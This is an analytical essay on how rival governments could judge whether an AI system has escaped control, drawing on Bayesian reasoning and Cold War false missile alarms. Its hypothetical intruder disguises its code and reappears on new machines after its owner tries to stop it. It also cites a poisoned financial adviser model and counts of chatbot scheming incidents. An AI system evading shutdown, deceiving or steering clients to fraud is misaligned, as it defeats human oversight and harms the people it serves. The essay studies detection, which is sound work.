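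| Thousands of attempts an hour, with a new method seconds after each block | Expected | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| No money missing after a day | Expected | Possible | Expected | Possible |
| Passwords for these banks were on sale in criminal markets last week | Unlikely | Expected | Possible | Unlikely |
| The attempts stop when a security company switches off its agent | Expected | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
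| The intruder reappears on new machines after its owner tries to stop it | Unlikely | Possible | Possible | Expected |

The speed of the attack alarmed everyone, but it does not help in choosing between these explanations. Heuer compares such evidence to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but is little help in identifying the illness.

The three experts whom Bollinger and colleagues consulted on behaviour also considered timing weak evidence, because an AI system can work only during office hours and human attackers can randomise theirs. They preferred to look at what the intruder produces. They argued that a person does the minimum needed and might disguise one function, while an autonomous system might disguise an entire codebase. Another sign is a mismatch between skill and goal, such as the abilities of a state agency used for something trivial. These are the opinions of three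 people, and Bollinger and colleagues had no confirmed loss of control to test them on. The signs would also do little to distinguish a runaway system from a capable agent following a rival state's vague order.

Heuer recommends trying to disprove explanations, since analysts can find plenty of evidence for almost any of them. An explanation without evidence is only unproven, and analysts should keep it on the list until they find evidence against it. This matters most for deception, because a well-planned deception leaves few traces. Analysts should also check whether any evidence they would expect under an explanation is missing. If criminals were behind the intrusion, for example, analysts might expect a ransom demand by Wednesday.

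Experiments have not shown that the matrix makes analysts more accurate, and in one, analysts who used it did slightly worse than a control group. But two governments could each fill in the same matrix and compare the results cell by cell to see where they disagree.

Rival states may disagree honestly because one has access to more evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine an AI financial adviser that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The company that built the model can examine its training data, and traces the behaviour to poisoned examples with high confidence. The firm that uses the adviser has only logs and reaches medium confidence. An outside regulator, who sees only the outputs, can show that the behaviour is harmful but not whether the model or what people fed it is the cause. A government investigating a foreign company's model would often be in the regulator's position.

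### Bayes' rule in odds form

Officials can replace the words in each cell of the matrix with an estimate of how probable the evidence would be if that explanation were true. To compare two explanations, they divide one of these probabilities by the other. The result, called the *likelihood ratio*, is how many times more probable the evidence is under the first explanation than under the second. If the intruder's return to new machines has a probability of 80% when the system is out of control and 4% when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 20.

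The *prior* is the probability that a party gives an explanation before it sees the new evidence. Bayes' rule combines the two, and is simplest with odds instead of percentages. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9, because the explanation is true in one case for every nine in which it is false. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose State A initially assigns a 1% probability to the system being out of control, and State B assigns 10%. Both see the intruder return, and both accept a likelihood ratio of 20 for this evidence. State A's odds rise from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of 20/(20 + 99), or about 17%. State B's odds rise from 1:9 to 20:9, a probability of about 69%. The states then receive a second piece of evidence of the same strength.

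| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1% (1 to 99) | 10% (1 to 9) |
| After the first piece of evidence | 17% (20 to 99) | 69% (20 to 9) |
| If the second piece is independent | 80% (400 to 99) | 98% (400 to 9) |
| If the second piece only repeats the first | 17% (20 to 99) | 69% (20 to 9) |

The gap between the two states' probabilities grows from 9 percentage points to 52, then shrinks to 18. After the first piece of evidence, each government might suspect the other of bad faith, although both have reasoned correctly. State B's odds are 11 times State A's at every stage. Further independent evidence would not change this ratio, but it would eventually bring both probabilities close to 100%, or close to zero if it pointed the other way.

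Repeated evidence should not change either state's estimate, because its likelihood ratio is 1. Suppose a security company publishes the first report and the police then issue a bulletin based on it. Once the company has published its report, the bulletin is equally likely to appear whether or not the system is out of control. If State A counted the bulletin as new evidence, it would put the probability that the system is out of control at 80%, when the evidence supports only 17%. Many pairs of reports are partly independent, such as those from two tools that read the same log. In those cases the second report should count, but for less than if it were fully independent.

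Two governments can also draw different likelihood ratios from the same evidence. "Not out of control" covers several explanations, and a state has to average over them, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. Suppose the intruder's return has a probability of 80% if the system is out of control, 2% if the cause is a software fault, and 40% if a rival state is attacking. A government that sees a fault as the only serious alternative gets a ratio of 40, while one that has an attack in mind instead gets a ratio of 2. Officials who disagree about how strongly a log supports loss of control should therefore check which alternative explanations each of them is considering.

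### When acting costs less than waiting

A government also needs to know what each kind of mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the event is dangerous. Let *F* be the cost of acting on a false alarm, and *M* the cost of a missed danger, meaning the extra loss compared with acting in time. If the government acts, it pays *F* when the event turns out to be harmless, so acting costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average. If it waits, it pays *M* when the event turns out to be dangerous, which costs *pM* on average. Acting is cheaper when:

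*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*

Adding *pF* to both sides gives *p*(*F* + *M*) > *F*, and therefore:

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

The right-hand side is the *action threshold*, the probability of danger above which acting costs less, on average, than waiting.

Doctors have long had the same rule for deciding whether to treat a patient who may be ill. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Substituting *M* for *B* and *F* for *H* gives *F*/(*F* + *M*).

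Suppose both governments have the same evidence and put the probability of a runaway system at 30%. Missing it would cost either country $18 billion. In one country, shops still take cash, so a needless shutdown of the payment system would cost only $2 billion. That government should shut the system down if the probability is above 2/(2 + 18), or 10%, so it should act now. In the other country, people pay for nearly everything by phone, and a needless shutdown would cost $12 billion. Its threshold is 12/(12 + 18), or 40%, so it should wait. If the first government accuses the second of ignoring the evidence, it has mistaken a disagreement about costs for one about facts. Offering to lend emergency cash or share the cost of a shutdown would do more good than sending another technical report.

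States can also disagree about the probability and still agree to act. If State A puts it at 17% and State B at 69%, and both have a threshold of 10% for acting, both should act and can argue about the probability later.

Each response has its own threshold, which is close to zero for preserving logs and far higher for sabotaging a rival's data centre, where *F* includes the risk of starting a war. States also tend to count only the harm to themselves. If one state cuts a shared cable because of a false alarm, part of *F* falls on the other state, which would want a higher threshold.

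A government can also look for more evidence before it decides. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), by the doctors Pauker and Kassirer, sets two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should leave the patient alone if the probability is below the lower threshold, treat at once if it is above the upper one, and test only if it is in between, where the result could change the decision. In a crisis, this middle range shrinks as the intruder spreads, because every hour of testing adds to the expected loss.

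Djulbegovic and colleagues report that doctors have rarely used the formula, partly because its thresholds seemed implausibly far from those they follow in practice. The harms it compares are also hard to estimate for an event with no precedent. An official who believes that a runaway AI system could do a thousand times more damage than a needless shutdown would get a threshold of about 0.1% and have to act on almost every alarm.

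### Why most alarms about rare events are false

If states acted on almost every alarm, they would mostly be acting on false ones. Suppose a monitoring system examines a million unusual events, and one in 10,000 is a real case of an AI system out of control. If it catches 99% of the real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will raise 99 real alarms and 9,999 false ones.

- Of the 100 real cases, it flags 99 and misses one.
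- Of the 999,900 harmless events, it flags 9,999.

There are about a hundred false flags for each true one, so a flagged event has only about a 1% chance of being real. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, because the flag is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 99, but the prior odds were 1 to 9,999. Someone who concludes from a "99% accurate" monitor that the danger is 99% certain has ignored the *base rate*, the share of all events that are real.

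Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, found that the false alarm rate is the factor that limits a system for detecting computer intruders. With the numbers above, a monitor that caught every real case would add only one true flag to the 99. If the monitor instead wrongly flagged only one harmless event in 10,000, there would be about 100 false flags, and a flagged event would have about an even chance of being real. A second check as accurate as the original monitor would have the same effect if it were independent of it, because it would clear all but about 100 of the 9,999 false flags and keep 98 of the 99 true ones. Petrov doubted the 1983 missile warning partly because of how it compared with other evidence.

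Acting on every flag would be worthwhile only if a missed danger were more than about 101 times as harmful as a false alarm. Ignoring flags would make the monitor pointless, as *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out. Existing tools don't easily solve this problem. A security engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that after years of trying to flag abnormal behaviour automatically, "we never really succeeded at that".

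The figure of one in 10,000 is invented, and nobody knows the true rate. The closest count Bollinger and colleagues cite is from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. It searched more than 183,000 chatbot conversations posted publicly by users and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming by the AI, or about four in a thousand. But people are more likely to post a conversation if something odd happened in it, and most such incidents are presumably far milder than a loss of control.

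The base rate also depends on who has already looked at an event. Real cases would be extremely rare among all the alerts that banks receive overnight, but they should be more common among the few that engineers still can't explain after six hours. If State A's 1% refers to all intrusions of this kind and State B's 10% refers only to those its engineers couldn't explain, the two governments can settle much of their disagreement by describing how they screen events.

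### Aumann's theorem on agreeing to disagree

A famous result in mathematics suggests that two reasonable parties should not stay apart for long. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people must give an event the same probability if three conditions hold:

- They had the same prior before either received any private information.
- Each has updated it correctly by Bayes' rule.
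- Their current probabilities are *common knowledge*. Both know them, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

Their private evidence may be completely different, and they need not reveal it to each other.

To prove this, suppose State A puts the probability of danger at 70%, State B puts it at 40%, and both figures are common knowledge. Let *S* be the set of all situations consistent with their common knowledge. State A's possible private evidence divides *S* into separate parts. State A would say 70% in each part, since otherwise its 70% would not be common knowledge. If the probability of danger is 70% in every part, it is 70% in *S* as a whole. State B's evidence divides *S* into different parts, but the same reasoning gives a probability of 40% for *S*. Both figures come from the same prior and describe the same set, so they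 cannot differ.

Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin of unknown bias, where every possible bias is equally likely at the outset. Two people each toss it once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. But someone who had tossed the coin four times and seen three heads would also say 2/3. If neither person knows how many tosses the other made, they may need to exchange estimates more than once.

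Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that such an exchange of probabilities reaches agreement in a finite number of rounds if each side's evidence can take only finitely many forms. The two sides may repeat the same conflicting numbers for many rounds and agree only in the last. They may also agree on a different number than they would have reached by pooling their evidence. This is rare when they state exact figures, because a listener can work out the speaker's evidence from them. An official who says "about 70%" reveals much less, so governments should exchange the evidence itself where they can.

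Rival governments fail to meet several of Aumann's conditions, most obviously the common prior. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) calls a common prior a very strong assumption that is unlikely to hold even between two humans. State A and State B reached 17% and 69% from the same evidence only because their priors differed. Aumann discusses the economist John Harsanyi's view that such differences should always come from differences in information. If Harsanyi was right, State B has some past experience behind its 10% prior and could explain it. But Aumann notes that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree strongly about probabilities, perhaps because of biases in how they reason.

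The exchange also has to be honest. In Aumann's account, two people make their probabilities common knowledge by telling each other and trusting what they hear. *Monologues, dialogues, and common priors* (2022) assumes truthful reports because the two parties do not compete. Rival governments have reasons to withhold or distort evidence.

Spying cannot replace an open exchange, even when it yields accurate figures. If State A learns State B's estimate from an intercepted cable, State B doesn't know that State A has it. Aumann gives an example in which two people know each other's probabilities, 1/2 and 1/3, and still disagree because one of them is unsure whether the other knows. Two governments that state their estimates on the same call come much closer to common knowledge.

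Later work has relaxed some of the conditions. *Common $p$-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (2025) describes versions of the theorem in which the parties need only believe things with high probability, not know them. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) is part of a line of research that replaces perfect reasoning with calibration, which roughly means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A government could demonstrate calibration on ordinary cyberattacks, but not on losses of control, because there are no confirmed cases. Different priors and mistrust therefore remain the main obstacles.

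### Signs that the weighing is going wrong

Bayes' rule divides 100% among the explanations on the list, so one can reach 95% merely because the others are worse, even if the true explanation isn't listed. Evidence that was improbable under every listed explanation suggests that one is missing. Officials should reserve some probability for "something else" and bring in people from different fields if it starts to rise. They should also check whether any government has left its own companies and agencies off the list, or has ruled out its rival because the rival "would have nothing to gain". *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, another chapter of Heuer's book, warns that assumptions about another country's interests can influence a conclusion more than the evidence does.

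If officials grow more confident although nobody has collected new evidence, they are probably counting some evidence twice. Two reports that share a timestamp, an odd phrase or a mistake may come from the same source. This repetition can be hard to see between governments. For example, State A sends State B a warning, State B's cyber agency includes it in an assessment, and State A then reads the assessment as confirmation of its warning. Someone on each side should trace every important item to the person or machine that first recorded it.

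When officials argue about consequences as if they were arguing about facts, their estimates of the danger change with the response under discussion. A finance ministry might put the danger at 10% when the proposal is to shut down the payment system, and at 40% an hour later when it is only to preserve logs. Another sign is a statement such as "we can't risk assuming this is harmless", which is about the size of *M* rather than *p*. To keep the two quantities separate, each government can have its analysts write down a probability before anyone mentions a response, and separately ask its ministers how high that probability would have to be for them to act.

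## Checking an alarm before acting on it

Officials who can't tell whether an alarm is real need to look for more evidence, and they need to know how long they can spend looking. Officers watching for nuclear missiles during the Cold War often checked alarms this way, usually within minutes. Historians can now follow four false alarms in some detail: American ones in November 1979 and June 1980, a Soviet one in September 1983, and a Russian one in January 1995.

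### How the American system checked itself

The United States used satellites to detect the heat of a missile's engine and ground radars to track the missile itself. The two kinds of sensor measure different physical effects, so whatever causes a false reading in one should rarely cause one in the other. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, called this cross-check a fundamental feature of the design.

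Most sensor data went to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America. NORAD sent its analysis to three other command posts, including those of the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. A Soviet intercontinental missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one fired from a submarine could arrive sooner.

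When the data were ambiguous, duty officers at the four posts held a *missile display conference*. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a *threat assessment conference* brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A *missile attack conference* would bring in the president. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. Four alarms led to a threat assessment conference, and none led to a missile attack conference. The sensors could stay sensitive despite the base-rate problem because a first check that took little effort removed nearly all the harmless detections.

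Two of those four alarms came from real objects. In October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, mistook an old rocket body falling out of orbit for a missile fired from a submarine, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. In March 1980, the sensors correctly detected Soviet missiles launched from the Kuril Islands for training, but the area that one of them might hit included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that the conference ended after five minutes, once officers had worked out that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, on Soviet territory.

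### Exercise data on live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack of 1,400 missiles (the National Security Archive's figure). Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains why the false alarm was hard to dismiss. Earlier false warnings had not looked like an all-out attack, and this one appeared in more than one command centre, so it did not look like a local glitch. But the centres were all displaying output from NORAD's computers, so their agreement added no independent evidence.

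In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account of the check to the White House. The display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines, but within a minute officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the radars detected none and the satellites had recorded no launches. Brown added that the satellites and radars were working normally, which matters because a broken sensor would also detect nothing.

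A threat assessment conference judged the alarm false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Support Division's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from when the data first appeared until NORAD was confident, perhaps because the two counts start or end at different points. By then ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off. The president was not aboard, and no nuclear-armed aircraft moved.

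The attack was a simulation that software for testing NORAD's computers had sent to the regular warning display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer and been told there was no money. The officers established within minutes that there was no attack, but months of investigation never fully explained the cause, and NORAD's commander later admitted that engineers could not reproduce the exact failure.

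### Brezhnev's complaint to Carter

The Soviet leadership would have read about the alarm in the American press. Historians do not know whether Soviet intelligence had already noticed it. On 13 November, Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin brought a message from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, who sent the text to Carter (Vance 1979). Brezhnev called the false signal "fraught with a tremendous danger" and asked what kind of mechanism could allow it. He said that errors in such matters had to be excluded, "not 99, but all 100 per cent". He had also read that nobody informed Carter or Brown, and concluded that the world could come to the brink without American leaders knowing.

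Brezhnev had a point about the president, because the officers had ended the alarm one level below the conference that would have included him. Senator Hart later asked NORAD why nobody had told the president or the defence secretary. Its officers replied that almost from the outset they had seen "a very high probability" that the warning was false.

Carter's advisers argued about what Brezhnev wanted. NATO was due to decide in December whether to deploy new nuclear missiles in Europe. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom called the message "an opening shot in a propaganda campaign". He wanted a sharp reply. Marshal Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet policy, was more sympathetic. In a State Department memo (1979), he wrote that false alerts were not rare, that complacency about them was disturbing, and that Washington would surely worry about a similar alarm on the Soviet side.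 He saw no need to send another protest. Brzezinski wrote "he is right!!" beside Odom's summary of that view.

The sharp version went out anyway, after Vance approved it by accident. It reached the Soviet embassy on 4 December, three weeks after Brezhnev's message. In it, the United States called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under "reliable control". On 19 December Soviet diplomats answered that they had written out of "profound and natural concern" and had not wanted a polemic. The National Security Archive describes this exchange based on the cables.

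The two governments already agreed that there had been no attack, but they disagreed about how dangerous the error was, and their messages did not narrow that disagreement. Yet Washington could have answered Brezhnev's question well, because it knew which sensors had contradicted the display and how quickly. The State Department's *Soviets and the False Missile Alert* (1979) set out the cause, the checks and the six-minute limit for NATO allies on 28 November, before anyone had replied to Moscow. Someone staffing an incident line should be able to tell a rival within a day what the false signal was, what contradicted it, which forces moved and when they stood down.

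Moscow raised the alarm through its ambassador, four days late, although it had a faster channel in the hotline. A September 1976 protocol had updated the hotline arrangements between the two capitals, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*.

### A failed chip, June 1980

At 2:26 a.m. in Washington on 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two incoming submarine-launched missiles, and soon 200. SAC called NORAD, whose screens showed nothing. Within two minutes, SAC still ordered its bomber crews to start their engines, because bombers on the ground would be easy targets. Six minutes into the alarm, SAC's screens showed 2,020 missiles. After twelve minutes, the Pentagon's screens showed 200 missiles, then 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly all landed already.

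Brown reported all this to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). Officers suspected an error from the start because the satellite and radar fields on the same screens were blank. Hart and Goldwater add two other clues: the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and they differed between command posts.

Closing the alarm took 32 minutes. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But a conference at that level also required Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post. As a result, the aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack, and it stayed up for hours.

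Investigators traced the error to a chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to the other posts. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending them a message in the same format as an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The failing chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own display got its data by a different route, so NORAD could not see what the other posts were receiving. On 6 June engineers recreated the conditions to find the fault, and SAC's crews started their engines again. That alert lasted 17 minutes.

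NORAD then changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack report, and installed a display of what it was sending. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews. The command posts also kept a voice line open at all times. The chip cost 46 cents, and the GAO, Congress's audit office, put the cost of the repairs and new test facilities at more than $16 million. The GAO judged that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Hart and Goldwater denied that the country had been close to nuclear war. Both judgements can be right, because forces can react prematurely by starting bomber engines without being close to dropping bombs.

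In a well-known story, Odom wakes Brzezinski at three in the morning to report a Soviet attack. Brzezinski waits for confirmation. A minute before Brzezinski plans to call the president, Odom calls back to say that other warning systems show nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dated this to November 1979, but the Arms Control Association dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits the story because the June alarm came at about that hour.

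Soviet officials also brought up the June alarms, and Secretary of State Edmund Muskie told Dobrynin that human judgement kept false signals from creating a danger of war. Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their screens and respond with an alert of their own. An official could only express hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

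### The Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983

The Soviet Union had fewer ways to check an alarm. Its radars could not detect American missiles until late in their flight, and its warning satellites had entered service only in December 1982. On the night of 26 September 1983, during a tense autumn, the satellite system's computer reported a missile launch from the United States, then several more a few minutes later.

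Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reconstructs what followed, relying for the duty officer's part on the journalist David Hoffman. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. They could also look directly at the picture from the satellite's sensors, and it did not confirm a launch. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported the alarm as false. He later gave three further reasons:

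- The United States was unlikely to attack without warning, even at a tense time.
- If it did attack, it would not send only a few missiles.
- The system was new and had produced false alarms before.

The picture came from the same satellites, so it was not a fully independent second source, but it bypassed the software, where the error lay. A military commission reportedly found that the program had misprocessed the signal in difficult lighting. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, an unsourced list on GlobalSecurity.org, identifies the lighting as sunlight reflected from clouds.

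Petrov's reasoning that a real attack would involve more missiles would have failed in November 1979, when a false alarm showed an attack as large as a real one might be. It could also have led him to dismiss a real launch of a few missiles. His doubts were sensible given the information he had, but direct evidence from the sensors is a safer basis for judging an alarm.

Podvig thinks it unlikely that Petrov's judgement prevented a nuclear war, as the popular version claims. The alarm apparently went automatically up the whole chain of command to the General Staff, which received such alarms fairly regularly. According to the unsourced list, no false warning left the satellite subsystem, but Podvig bases his account on named histories of the Soviet system. In either case, a launch would also have depended on other officers.

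Soviet procedure also allowed time to wait. If the leadership had believed the warning, the most it would probably have done was issue a *preliminary command*, which makes it physically possible to transmit a launch order but does not order a launch. The General Staff would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Podvig finds no evidence that the General Staff was considering action, and concludes that others would probably have recognised the alarm as false even without Petrov's report.

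This argument is strong, but it relies on a record that Podvig calls fragmentary, with almost no documents. The military also set up a high-level commission to investigate the alarm, so it took this one more seriously than most. Petrov's report helped the commanders reach the right answer, even if they would have reached it without him. Podvig describes no contact with Washington about the alarm, and the earliest source cited on it dates from 1993.

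### A Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It was much larger than any rocket launched from the site before. It flew towards the North Pole and was meant to reach about 1,500 km, which brought it into view of a Russian warning radar near Olenegorsk. The Russian warning system detected it and, by all indications, raised an alarm.

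Norway had given Russia notice of the launch, including the areas where ships should watch for falling parts. Podvig thinks this notice most likely never reached the radar's operators, and perhaps not the early-warning command centre either. Norway changed its notification procedures afterwards.

It is unclear how Russian officers checked the alarm or how long they took. Information about the launch reached a command centre in Moscow, and President Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his "nuclear briefcase", the terminal through which Russian leaders confer and can authorise a preliminary command. No knowledgeable source without a stake in the story has confirmed this, and some evidence suggests that aides demonstrated the briefcase to him the day after the launch. No account suggests that he issued a preliminary command.

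The same failure could easily occur in the bank case. One government might tell the other's finance ministry on Friday that a security company will be testing payment systems over the weekend. If nobody forwards the message, the engineers who see the intruder on Monday will still treat the test as an attack. A state that sends such a notice should ask which desk watches those systems and get a reply from it.

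### Why the checks worked

The four alarms had different causes, so the useful second source was different each time.

| Alarm | What contradicted it | Did this avoid the part that failed? | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Satellites and radars detected nothing | Yes, the fault was in NORAD's computers | Six to eight minutes |
| 3 June 1980 | Blank sensor fields, and different numbers at each post | Yes, the fault was in outgoing messages | Doubts at once, 32 minutes to close |
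| September 1983 | The satellite's picture showed no launch | Yes, though it came from the same satellites | No precise figure |
| January 1995 | Norway's notice, had it arrived | Yes, but the operators probably lacked it | No reliable figure |

Two sources are independent if a single error could not have produced both their reports. The second source must also be able to detect the danger if it exists, as the working radars could in 1979. When software makes the first assessment, officials need to be able to examine its inputs, as Petrov's crew did. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) raises this problem for AI in particular, because people usually don't know how an AI system reaches its conclusions and so can't be certain those conclusions are right.

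Missile officers also knew roughly how long a missile takes to arrive, so they could decide how much of that time to spend on checking. Officials facing an AI intruder would have no known arrival time to work from. They would have to estimate how fast the harm was growing, set a deadline themselves and revise it as the intruder infected more machines.

A deadline is useful only if someone has the authority to wait until it expires. SAC's commander could send crews to their aircraft and call them back, but could not send them to attack. The Soviet Union planned to absorb a first strike and then retaliate, which reduced the pressure to act on a warning. Podvig thinks this was perhaps the most important protection. Officers also have to be willing to doubt an order. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an automatic order to go on combat alert, and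 officers at all but one recognised it as a mistake.

Hart and Goldwater recommended separating the job of deciding whether the country was under attack from the job of responding. Officers who must get bombers off the ground have reason to believe a warning early. Officials' duties might also affect their judgment in an AI incident, since those responsible for keeping banks open have reason to be slow to believe a warning.

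### What alarms settled inside one state can show

As far as the records show, officers of one state settled each of the four alarms on their own, without asking the other side whether it had attacked. Brezhnev's complaint came after the danger had passed. This counts against the claim that rival states need to agree on what is happening in every crisis. Good instruments and procedures on one side were enough in missile warning, where a mistake could have killed millions.

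A phone call to Moscow would have added little during the American alarms. Soviet officials would have denied an attack whether or not one was under way, so their denial would have had a likelihood ratio close to 1. A working radar that detected nothing was far better evidence, and relying on it did not require trusting the Soviets. But in 1995, information from abroad would probably have prevented the alarm. Washington and Moscow later planned shared warning centres to provide such information routinely.

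The missile officers also had a simpler question to answer, which was whether missiles were in the air. Their own satellites and radars could detect that, and they did not need to know what the other side intended or whether it was in control of its weapons. For an AI event, the best second source may be a log on a server in the rival's country, in which case one state cannot complete the check alone.

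The good outcomes are weak evidence that checking inside one state is safe. If each alarm had carried a one-in-five chance of catastrophe, all four would still have ended safely about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The 147 American conferences of 1979 and 1980 are a larger sample. If each had carried a 2% risk, the chance of all of them ending safely would have been only about 5%, which suggests that the risk was lower. But if one of those alarms had led to nuclear war, there might be no historians left to count them, so anyone who can study the record will find that its alarms ended without nuclear war, however dangerous they were.

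Survivors can still learn something from how far each false alarm got. If false alarms had often come close to disaster, we would expect some of the known ones to have been stopped only by the last safeguard. Officers stopped the American alarms before they reached the president, and there is no sign that Soviet or Russian leaders issued a preliminary command. This is evidence of safety, but governments controlled which cases became known. For example, the public learned of a six-second alarm on 28 May 1980 only decades later.

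Lucky timing may also have helped. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, thinks the American alarms could have gone worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis. Officers might then have launched the bombers. Officers who would accept a second source as decisive on a quiet night might doubt it during a confrontation, especially if they had reason to think the enemy had disabled their sensors.

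The sample also contains no real attack, so it provides evidence about how officers handled false alarms but almost none about whether they would miss an attack. Brown worried that repeated false alarms would cause officers to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers who dismissed the stray data in June 1980 would have recognised a genuine attack that followed it. An adversary who understood this weakness could set off several false alarms before attacking, and an AI system probing a bank's defences might have the same effect unintentionally.

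## Finding out how the other side reads the same event

In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland armed aircraft. NATO's officers regarded the exercise as a yearly drill, while some Soviet officers may have feared it was cover for an attack. Missile officers could settle a false alarm without knowing what the enemy was thinking, but here the uncertainty was about motives. American analysts spent years disagreeing about what the Soviet alert meant, and historians still disagree.

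### RYaN and the tension of 1983

Relations between the superpowers were very poor that autumn. NATO was about to deploy new American missiles in Western Europe, and Soviet officials claimed these could reach Moscow. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told East Germany's security chief that the Soviets had been certain it was a spy plane. The historian Simon Miles quotes the conversation from East German files in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020).

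Soviet commanders also had older reasons to fear a surprise attack. Many remembered the German invasion of 1941, and the Soviet Union had itself used exercises as cover for sending troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968.

The KGB looked for signs of an American first strike through RYaN, a programme named after the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". By mid-1981 it had told its posts worldwide to report possible preparations for a strike, according to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), an inquiry by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. In February 1983 Moscow sent some posts a preliminary list of signs. An East German list from November 1984 included unusually full car parks, officials leaving dinners abruptly, large blood drives, museums evacuating their collections, and the mass slaughter of livestock. The KGB hoped that computers would eventually weigh the signs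 together.

### What was new in the 1983 exercise

Able Archer was a command post exercise, in which headquarters exchange messages but no troops fight. In the script, Warsaw Pact forces invade West Germany with chemical weapons, and NATO eventually responds with nuclear ones. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exercise quotes a British report of March 1984 that lists what had changed since earlier years:

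- Headquarters used substantially different procedures and message formats for moving from conventional to nuclear war.
- They put more emphasis on messages to subordinate commands.
- NATO forces had begun earlier exercises already on general alert. In 1983 they moved on paper from normal readiness through each stage of alert.

A Soviet listener could therefore have followed an alliance preparing for war step by step. The National Security Archive (2013) counts at least four departures from routine, including an airlift of 19,000 American soldiers under radio silence and slips of the tongue in which officers called bomber flights nuclear "strikes".

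Miles writes that the National Security Council kept President Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of the exercise to signal that it was only a rehearsal.

### The Soviet alert and General Perroots's decision

On the evening of 2 November, Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert. Each regiment had orders to arm one squadron and keep it ready to attack within 30 minutes. If every regiment complied, at least 108 aircraft were on alert. One squadron asked to leave off its jamming equipment because of an unexpected weight problem, which suggested to American analysts that it was loading weapons it had never carried before.

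These details come from a January 1989 memo by Leonard Perroots, who was the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe at the time of the episode. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the later American debate reproduces the memo. The Advisory Board also found that Soviet helicopters had carried nuclear weapons from storage to air units. Soviet commanders stopped all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat.

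Perroots learned of the East German alert on 5 November and told his commander, General Billy Minter, that it was probably a reaction to Able Archer. Minter asked whether to raise the readiness of real American forces. Perroots advised him to watch and wait, because the evidence did not justify an alert. Within days the Soviet units returned to normal.

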